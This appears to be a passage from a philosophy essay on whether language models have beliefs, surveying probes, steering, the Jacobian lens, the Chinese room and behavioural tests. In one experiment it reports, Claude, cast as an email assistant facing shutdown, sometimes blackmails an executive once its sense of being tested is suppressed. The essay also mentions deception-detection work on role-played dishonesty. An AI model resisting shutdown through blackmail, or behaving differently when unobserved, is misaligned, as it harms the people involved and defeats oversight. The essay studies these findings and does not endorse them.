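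The scores below 50% are what we would expect if the probes partly ignored negation. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, so it would get only about 18% of the negated facts right. The actual scores fall between this and the 50% expected from guessing. Whatever the probes had found, it correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

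Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The program may learn to recognise grass, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. They expect that adding more negated sentences to the training set would produce better probes, but they think a more general problem would remain. Researchers can only label a sentence if its truth is uncontroversial, so most people will also believe the true sentences in the training set, and anyone can look them up. A probe for "commonly believed" would then do as well as a probe for "true". The two would give different answers on disputed questions, such as the effects of a higher minimum wage, where we can't check which probe is right.

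### Probes without labels

Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. They used pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If a model represents one as true, it should represent the other as false. Let *p*⁺ be the probe's number for the first statement and *p*⁻ its number for the second. The training procedure looks for a probe that makes this penalty small:

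> (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that always gives 0.5, but the second part gives that probe a penalty of 0.25. A probe that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of only 0.0001. Neither part uses information about which statement is true.

Burns and colleagues reported that their method was often over 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers when asked whether the statements were true. This suggested that a model might represent a statement as true but output that it is false. However, the method was just 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the only model in the study that worked in the way described above.

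When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, their probes had very small penalties but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one, although about half of each kind were true. It had learned to detect "not", which was enough to keep the penalty small. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the vectors to prevent this, but that did not work on these sentences.

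Levinstein and Herrmann admit that a better way of rescaling might work. Their deeper objection is that properties other than truth also yield probabilities that sum to 1. For any statement, the probability that it is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is 1. So a probe could satisfy the requirement perfectly without finding what the model represents as true.

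### Four standards for a belief-like state

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common approach to testing whether a language model has beliefs, which is to list the functions that characterise belief and check whether some state inside the model performs them. This resembles Lewis's procedure for pain, in which we first say what role the state has and then look for what fills it. Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

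Accuracy requires that the beliefs we read from a model be mostly true, at least on questions where we would expect it to know the answer. A model's beliefs can help explain why it performs so well only if many of them are true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would begin by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy.

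A coherent state assigns the same value to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite values to a sentence and its negation. It also assigns values to combinations of sentences. If we can read off whether the model believes that Paris is in France and whether it believes that Proust was French, we should also be able to read off whether it believes the two claims joined by "and". If the values changed whenever we rephrased a sentence, it would be hard to say which value reflected the model's belief.

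Uniformity means that the same way of reading a model's activations works across topics, such as cities, numbers and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein want this mainly for a practical reason, since without it we couldn't read a model's beliefs on topics where we don't already know the answers. They accept that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way. They also admit that the requirement goes against the spirit of theories, such as Ryle's and Dennett's, on which belief needs no inner representation. The evidence when they wrote was not encouraging, as Marks and Tegmark had found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when they negated the statements.

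An example in the earlier paper best explains the last standard, use. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, and you make good forecasts by reversing his. Your forecasts depend entirely on what he says, but they are not his beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe might extract something from a model that the model never uses.

To test whether a model uses the representation, we could push its activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and then ask it what to take out in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is some evidence that it does. But the right result is often hard to predict. If we change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, we know that it should follow the word with "is" rather than "are". A change in belief has no such fixed effect, because what a system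 says also depends on its aims. A system that aims to inform us and one that aims to deceive us both do better with true beliefs, but they will say different things. The same difficulty arose in defining Maria's beliefs by her behaviour.

### What later tests found

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four. They trained linear probes on the vectors that layers pass on and on the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In large models, the activations strongly reflected whether a statement was true. Steering along the directions the probes found reliably changed what the models did, and probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across topics. But coherence was only moderate, which matters because the earlier probes had failed on coherence. The results were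 particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief.

We shouldn't expect models to be perfectly coherent, since people aren't either. A moderate result could mean that the model's states are only partly coherent, or that the probes measure them imperfectly. The finding about uniformity is also limited, because training a probe on varied data favours whatever the topics have in common. The probe's success shows that the model has a direction shared across topics, but not that the model relies on it more than on topic-specific directions.

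How much we learn from steering depends on which behaviour changes. If a steered model answers "true" where it would have answered "false", the added vector may only have made the word "true" more likely. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes a better test. Language models often fail to take back a wrong answer, even when they have the knowledge to correct it. Probes showed that the models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and the answers they took back as incorrect, even when this did not match the facts. Steering this representation changed whether the models took an answer back.

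If a probe is always accurate, we can't tell whether it has found what the model treats as true or just something that correlates with truth. We can distinguish the two when the model is wrong. In these experiments, the model's behaviour matched its inner state rather than the facts, as we would expect if that state were something like a belief.

Belief also comes in degrees, and a rational person revises hers in response to evidence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a test of whether language models track probabilities in a similar way. The experimenters gave ordinary language models long strings of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between states nobody can observe. The symbols are only clues to the current state, as colleagues' wet coats are clues to the weather for someone in a windowless office. An ideal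 observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and update it after every symbol. The experimenters fitted a linear probe to the models' activations at 1,000 positions in each string and tested it on 4,000 others. They could read the ideal observer's probabilities from the activations.

Predicting the next symbol already requires computing its probability, so the experimenters had to check whether the activations contained anything more. In one of their processes, a linear probe can't distinguish next-symbol probabilities from those of an ideal observer, and there they correctly found nothing extra. "Belief state" is a technical name for the ideal observer's probabilities, and tracking them for a string of symbols is very different from believing that a bus is late. But the experiment weakens Shanahan's argument, since a program trained to predict the next symbol can apparently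 also track the unseen process that produces the symbols.

### What Chalmers wants beyond concepts

Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew it was representing a war as having broken out, we would still need to know whether it believed this, wanted it, or was supposing it for the sake of argument. He therefore calls for **propositional interpretability**, which means explaining a system by its attitudes to whole propositions. Ideally, this would produce a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they occur. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move is 80% likely to win, and then the goal of making that move.

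Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974, asking how to work out the beliefs and desires of an imaginary man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but we can have nearly all the facts about an AI system's computations. We would still need a theory of which computations amount to which attitudes. Chalmers thinks such a theory will probably have to combine what a state carries information about with how the system uses that state, as the physical accounts of aboutness do. No such theory is complete, so he expects the programme to take decades.

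He sees merit in each of four current methods, but none of them can produce a thought log. The first, causal tracing, looks for where a model stores a fact. Researchers gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and garbled the activations for the tower's name until the model stopped answering "Paris". They then restored the original activations a piece at a time and found that one middle layer was especially important for recovering "Paris". After they adjusted that layer, the model said that the tower was in Rome and even advised people to fly there to see it. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could easily complete that sentence. The method also handles only one fact at a time and doesn't reveal a model's goals.

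Ordinary training may change what a model says more thoroughly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared models trained on a false fact with models only given it in a prompt. The trained models kept to the false fact when asked to criticise a text that contained it, and when another model argued against it, while the prompted models often gave it up. This is evidence about behaviour, not about any particular activation pattern, but we would expect a lasting belief to persist in this way.

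Probes do somewhat better on Chalmers's test when the proposition is simple. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to play Othello and used probes to read from its activations whether each square held a black or white piece. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. However, they needed a separate probe for each proposition, and they had to know the true state of the board to train it. In 2024, Feng and colleagues reduced the need for separate probes by using one for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name the model had connected with which country. They could then decode "Greg lives in Italy" from its parts.

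Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each activation vector down into a combination of a few features from a very large set. In 2024, researchers trained one on Claude 3 Sonnet that had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge. But we can't tell from a list of active features such as *Australia* and *hot* whether the model represents Australia as hot, let alone whether it believes this.

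Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" resembles a thought log because it is already in sentences and may include goals and probabilities, but it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer and can leave out a great deal.

### Words a model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a new way to read activations, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the Jacobian lens. The method asks what would happen to a model's output if we changed an activation vector very slightly. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change there would affect the vectors at the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones, and average the effect over a thousand texts. The result is a table of numbers, or matrix:

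> *J* = the average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Here *h*(layer) is the vector at the chosen layer, *h*(final) is a vector at the last layer, and the fraction is the rate at which *h*(final) changes as we change *h*(layer). If we multiply an activation vector by *J* and convert the result into words as the model would after its last layer, we get a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging is meant to pick out words that the model is ready to use in many situations, not just the word it is about to produce. Anthropic calls the patterns made up of a few such words at a time the "J-space".

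Many of the words on the list appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of Claude completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears on the list partway through the layers, and Claude answers "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6", so the pattern affects the answer.

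They also asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time. Claude answered with Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. This is the best evidence of use so far, because one change had four different effects, each appropriate to the question. The change can't just have made one particular answer more likely.

In one experiment that bears more directly on belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before Claude had written anything, and the model did not resort to blackmail. When the researchers removed the patterns connected with being in a test, it sometimes did. It is natural to say that the model believed the situation was staged and that this belief affected its behaviour.

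That may be right, but the lens shows single words, so Chalmers's question about *kill* and *humans* applies here too. "Fake" could belong to a judgement that the emails are fake, a suspicion that they might be, or a thought about how the executive's family has been deceived. The effect on blackmail makes the first two more plausible than the third, but doesn't show which of those two is correct. Anthropic's researchers call the lens imperfect because it misses many concepts that take more than one token to express and gives mostly unreadable results in about the first third of the layers. Their main results also concern Anthropic's own models, although *J-Space*, an outside discussion of the method, includes a small example on a model anyone can download.

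Most of what Claude does doesn't depend on the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and could find facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero.

In another test, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Maria similarly told visitors about the new bus stop but walked to the old one. If the model's belief about the passage is the pattern in its J-space, then it believes the passage is in French, even while other parts of the model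 correctly treat it as Spanish.

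## Whether "the model believes" is a claim about activation patterns

When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in one small part of Claude's activations, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in Spanish. Whether it believed that the passage was in French depends partly on what we are claiming when we say so. We can read "the model believes that the passage is in French" in at least three ways:

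- **The meaning reading.** The sentence means that a certain activation pattern is present in the model.
- **The inner-state reading.** The sentence means that the model is in some state that does the job of this belief. The belief is that state, which may turn out to be an activation pattern.
- **The evidence reading.** The sentence describes what the model is disposed to do. An activation pattern can be evidence that the description is true, as a fever is evidence of an infection, but the belief is not the pattern.

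The view that "the model believes" means something about activation patterns is wrong about how people talk now, for the reasons Place gave about consciousness and brain processes. People who have never heard of activation patterns understand each other when they say that a chatbot believes the museum is open on Mondays. A researcher could still decide to use "believes" to name a pattern she has found, but using the word that way would give odd results.

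### A vector copied into another network

Suppose that one network produces the vector (1, 0.5, 0.5) when it processes "Paris is in France", and that its later layers use this vector to answer "true". We then copy the vector into a separately trained network whose vectors also have three numbers. In the second network, these numbers may have nothing to do with truth or Paris, and might make it write about an unrelated topic such as fruit. The second network now contains the same pattern, but nobody would conclude that it believes that Paris is in France.

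If the researcher says she meant the pattern as it occurs in the first network, then "believes that Paris is in France" would need a new meaning for every network, and we could never say that two networks believe the same thing.

The inner-state reading easily explains the case. The vector was a belief in the first network because of what produced it and what the later layers did with it, but it does not have that role in the second. Similarly, the letters g-i-f-t spell a word for a present in English and a word for poison in German.

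### Two models that agree outwardly

Suppose that two models always give the same answers about Paris, but researchers find quite different patterns inside them. This would not be surprising, since one belief can have any number of different expressions in different systems of symbols, as Searle (1980) points out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. On the inner-state reading, both models believe that Paris is in France, but the belief is a different state in each. We can treat the two models as Lewis treated people and molluscs in pain. "This model's belief that Paris is in France" may refer to a particular pattern, but "this model believes that Paris is in France" means only that some state of the model plays the role of that belief.

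The evidence reading also implies that both models believe that Paris is in France. The two readings disagree if no state in the second model plays the role of that belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention research suggesting that the network trained on Othello chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules, not a few general principles. We can imagine a model that answers questions about Paris in this way, with one rule for the Eiffel Tower, another for the French parliament, and no state that all its answers depend on. On the evidence reading, it still believes that Paris is in France, because it does everything the first model does. On the inner-state reading, it probably doesn't, unless we count the whole set of rules as one state. Armstrong and Dennett would disagree in the same way about Nora and the device in her skull.

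### Beliefs when nobody is running the model

A model has activations only while it is running. If its beliefs were activation patterns, it would have no beliefs when it was stopped, and it would lack most of them while writing about any one subject. But people say that a model knows where Paris is even while it is writing a poem about the sea, just as a person knows this while asleep.

Goldstein and Levinstein, like Chalmers, place lasting (dispositional) representations in the weights and passing (occurrent) ones in the activations. On the inner-state reading, a model's stored belief that Paris is in France must then be some condition of the weights. It is hard to say which condition, because a single weight can contribute to answers on many topics, so there may be no part or feature of the weights that belongs to this belief alone. Place's comparison with horsepower, which belongs to the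 whole engine, may fit stored beliefs in models better than it fits beliefs in people.

The evidence reading requires only that the model would give the right answers if somebody ran it. But a file on a disk can't answer anything until somebody loads it onto a computer, so the disposition to answer correctly seems to belong to the file and the computer together.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if we can change it when we meet strong evidence against it, because we ought to change our beliefs in such cases and we ought to do only what we can do. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, whatever users tell it, so on her view the weights would not store beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still respond to evidence within a conversation, since it adapts to corrections and examples in the prompt. Helton's argument would then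 leave the model with occurrent beliefs but no stored ones. Further training can change the weights, but a company would be making that change, and Helton's argument is about believers revising their own beliefs.

Some systems store what they have learned in files outside the language model. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files for memories and plans. In 2023, researchers populated a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. Each agent recorded what it observed as English sentences in a file. A program then selected the relevant sentences and gave them to the language model, which wrote a plan for the day. One agent, which started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting every resident and asking what they would like to do at the party.

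Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. If they are right, a line of text can function as a belief, so the inner-state reading doesn't commit us to activation patterns. One might reply that the sentence is about the party only because English speakers use those words to talk about parties. In that case, the agent's belief might have to include the activation patterns that the sentence produces in the language model.

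### What a model sees in a forged photograph

Many recent models accept pictures as well as text. Suppose somebody pastes a bus into a photograph of an empty bus stop and shows the result to one of these models, which reports a bus at the stop. Does the model see a bus?

A genuine photograph could match the forged one in every pixel. With the same question and the same calculation, the model's activations would be identical for both pictures, but only the genuine one would connect it to a real bus. So, as with Macbeth's dagger, if "see" requires a real object, "the model sees a bus" is not a claim about activations alone.

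Anscombe called the other sense of "see" intentional. In this sense, the model sees a bus in both pictures, just as a gallery visitor can see a unicorn in a tapestry, and an activation pattern might be enough for that. The forged picture really is a picture of a bus, so the model makes a mistake only if it takes the picture as a record of what was at the stop and tells Maria to run.

We therefore need to know whether a pattern represents that the picture shows a bus or that there is a bus at the stop. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a test for misrepresentation that could help. Their example is a model that wrongly follows a singular subject with a plural verb. We first check whether a probe decodes "plural" from the activations. If it does, we change the pattern so that the probe decodes "singular", without changing the other activations. If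 the model then chooses the singular verb, this is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. They add that the test presupposes a theory of what the pattern is supposed to represent, since otherwise we couldn't call anything an error.

If the model called a lorry a bus, we could look for a pattern that wrongly represents the lorry as a bus and correct it. But if the model took a forged picture of a bus to be genuine, correcting the "bus" pattern would only make it misdescribe the picture. We would have to find and change whatever makes the model treat the picture as genuine. If we found such a state, it would be a better candidate for the false belief than the "bus" pattern.

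### Five conditions on representation

An activation pattern can be a belief only if it is about something. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that patterns in language models satisfy conditions from all five of the main physical theories of representation.

The first is that the pattern carries information about the world. Probes read the Othello board from a network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, although nobody had given the network the rules.

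The information must also affect what the system does, as it did when researchers changed the Othello network's representation of single squares. Other researchers have since traced longer chains of causes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which activates possible rhyming words before it writes the line that ends with one of them.

Fodor added that representations have to interact as they do in ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small network that learned to add as we do on a clock, where four hours after ten is two. At first it only memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. With more training it developed a general method, which amounts to adding numbers by placing them round a circle, and it became accurate on sums that were not in its training data.

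Other theories require the relations among representations to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 examples that paired words for reddish colours with the numbers computers use to specify them. GPT-3 could then produce the correct numbers for shades of blue, although it had only ever processed text. It must have had some representation of how red and blue are related.

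Finally, theories like Millikan's require a history of selection. Training keeps the weights that reduce a model's errors, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help animals survive. The comparison is not exact, because mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces errors. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because either process can give a state a function. It is less clear which function training gives a state. Millière and Buckner note that predicting the next word doesn't seem like a task that would select states for representing anything beyond text. They report an argument that later training can do so, because people reward the model for factually accurate answers.

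The evidence for representation is strong, but much of it comes from different networks. A network that plays Othello and one that adds numbers around a circle may each satisfy one condition very well, but this doesn't show that any single pattern in a chatbot satisfies all five. The conditions can also be satisfied to different degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly satisfy some of them, but reply that language models satisfy them more fully.

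They also don't think representation is enough for belief. A belief must also work with desires to guide action, and a slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. One answer is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that what it says varies more than what it believes. This may be true, but it would make the model's answers poor evidence of its beliefs, so we would need another way to identify them.

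### The Chinese room

Searle would say that none of this evidence is relevant, because no amount of symbol manipulation can make a symbol mean anything to the system that manipulates it. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People pass him questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. To people outside the room, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

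The argument dates from 1980, before language models existed, but it applies to any program, including one that multiplies vectors. If the argument is sound, an activation pattern can't be about buses just because of its place in a program.

Some of Searle's critics reply that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would it. This doesn't follow, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks, as a small cog can belong to a large clock. Searle can say that only a person understands, not a part of one, which is close to what Bennett and Hacker say about seeing. But that is an additional premise, and the story about the room doesn't support it.

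Others reply that the symbols would be about things if we put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle observes that this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also thinks the cameras add nothing, because he still wouldn't know what the symbols in the room were about if some of them came from a camera. But no nerve cell in Maria's brain knows what its inputs are about either, and she can still think about buses. Searle's ignorance would settle the matter only if he were the one supposed to understand the symbols.

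The concession that a program is not enough for aboutness matters more than the cameras, because defenders of belief in language models can make it too. Dretske, Millikan and Fodor explained aboutness by a state's connections with the world, how a system uses it, or its history, and never claimed that a program is enough. A network with the same weights as Claude could in principle arise by accident, and on Millikan's account its activation patterns would not be about anything.

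Many language models have learned only from text, so their connections with buses and cats are indirect. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing causes the patterns in the model. Ava has never seen Lionel Jospin, so her connection with him is also indirect, but she can still have beliefs about him.

Searle says that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers. He objects only to the claim that something could think solely because it runs the right program. But he doesn't say which causal powers matter. He compares the question to whether something chemically unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which we would have to investigate. Until somebody identifies the powers, we can't use the Chinese room to show that computer chips lack them, though it is still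 a reminder that good answers don't prove understanding.

### Belief and acceptance

Even if a pattern is about something and affects what the model does, it may not be a belief. In court, a barrister can treat her client's innocence as settled, whatever she thinks in private. Philosophers call this acceptance. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that current probes can't distinguish what a model believes from what it merely accepts. An accepted claim also affects behaviour, may turn up across many topics, and has to fit reasonably well with other accepted claims. So a pattern could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards without being a belief.

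We normally distinguish belief from acceptance by seeing what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while what a person accepts depends on what is at stake. To find out which a model has, we would have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what it does.

The paper concludes that behaviour should come first. Its argument shows that we need to observe a model in many settings, but we can also examine the model's activations in each of them. If an activation pattern stays the same when we raise the stakes and changes when we provide new evidence, we have some reason to call it a belief. The argument counts against the claim that one probe, tested on one list of sentences, has found a model's beliefs.

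The paper also warns that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. Results from the Othello network differed greatly depending on whether researchers described the squares by colour (black or white) or by owner (the player whose turn it was or the opponent). Studying behaviour has the same problem, because researchers must also decide how to describe what a model does.

### A test that uses only behaviour

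Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, can predict its answers to many questions about the same case. They used nine models and three kinds of case. In one, the model read a patient's medical details, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and they asked each model sixteen questions about each case, three about how likely something was and thirteen that asked for a decision.

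Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Suppose that the model can accept a bet that wins 2 points if a certain player is the werewolf and loses 1 point if he isn't. If *z* is its degree of belief that he is, the expected gain is

> 2*z* − (1 − *z*) = 3*z* − 1,

which is positive when *z* is more than one third. Another version of the question told the model to act if the probability was above 33.3%. A third said that missing the werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. A model that has a single degree of belief and follows its instructions should switch from "no" to "yes" at the same value of *z* each time.

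The experimenters estimated *z* for each case from some of a model's answers, without looking inside the model, and used it to predict the other answers, assuming that a higher *z* makes the model more likely to act. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them.

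The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when an otherwise identical problem was about a bet. The strongest models hardly showed such effects. One could also find out what they believed by asking them. For the best models, the answer to a single question about the probability was over 90% as predictive as all their other answers together.

These results help to answer the worry about instability, at least for decisions of this kind, because the best models remained predictable when a question was put differently. But a simple formula that calculates a patient's risk from her age and blood pressure, and compares it with a threshold, would also pass the test on kidney disease, and we wouldn't say that the formula believes she is ill. Unlike the formula, the models also passed in two unrelated subjects. Predictions for the best models remained accurate even when the experimenters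 fitted their equations to two of the subjects and tested them on the third.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. Dennett would disagree with such a sceptic, since he thinks that successful prediction of this kind makes something a believer. If beliefs are inner states, researchers can use the experiment to look for a state that varies with *z* and causes the answers. They could train a probe to read *z* instead of truth. Since *z* describes what the model treats as likely rather than what is true, such a probe would avoid one difficulty that Levinstein and Herrmann found with labels such as "true".

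### When there may be no answer

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it is hard at best to find out what current language models believe, and that there may sometimes be no definite answer. They think this because models so readily take on roles. If we tell a model to play a dishonest car dealer and it says that a wreck is in perfect condition, it may be trying to deceive, or it may only be writing the dealer's lines as we asked.

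Prompts also sometimes seem to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts itself across two conversations may therefore be sincere in both, in which case the contradiction is not deception.

On the evidence reading, we can describe how the model behaves with each prompt and accept that there is no further question about what it really believes, as Schwitzgebel does for people whose dispositions conflict. The inner-state reading is more likely to give an answer, because we could check whether the model represents the car as a wreck while praising it. But the pattern we find might represent what is true in the story rather than what the model takes to be true.

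### Who the believer is

It is unclear what "the model" refers to. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out several candidates for what has the mental states, if there are any. One is the model itself, the same network in every conversation. Another is a physical instance, such as a particular chip running the network at a particular time. A third is the network as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever machines run it.

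The physical instance is the least attractive candidate for the believer. If a conversation moved from one machine to another mid-sentence, we wouldn't say that one believer had vanished and another had taken over. The activation patterns would still be physical states of chips, just as Maria's belief may be a state of her brain even though the believer is Maria rather than her brain.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation with a model might be a separate agent. If we ask a model for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, the agent playing chess would want to win and have no interest in poetry. This would explain why models seem so inconsistent, since we would be comparing the opinions of different agents.

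Smolin and Wilder tested how much conversations with the same network differ. They asked two of their models to reason about a case five times each, then continued from each piece of reasoning several times and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which piece of reasoning the model had started with. Answers from one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers from another, but usually not as well as answers from the same piece did.

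Conversations with the same network start with the same information stored in its weights, so they tend to reach similar conclusions. But what a model concludes after thinking about a case can also depend on its activations, which vary with how the conversation went. We could therefore attribute stored beliefs to the network and passing judgements to the conversation. It would be strange to divide a person this way, but a person can't have thousands of separate conversations at once.

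A model can also play different characters within one conversation. Researchers have found directions in activation space, called persona vectors, that affect which sort of character a model adopts. *Where is the Mind?* argues that we should also take seriously the possibility that the mind is a character combined with either a single conversation or the whole model.

If we ask a model to play a character who believes the earth is flat, it doesn't follow that anything in the computer believes it. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't believe that he is the king of Scotland. We can say this because the actor has beliefs of his own, which he keeps when he stops acting. It is less clear that a model ever stops playing a character, since the helpful assistant that answers our everyday questions may be another one.

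We could look for states that stay the same when the character changes. If the model still represented the earth as round while arguing that it was flat, and used this representation to work out the shortest route for an aeroplane, we would have a reason to attribute the belief that the earth is round to something other than the character. If every such state changed with the character, there might be no beliefs except those of the characters.
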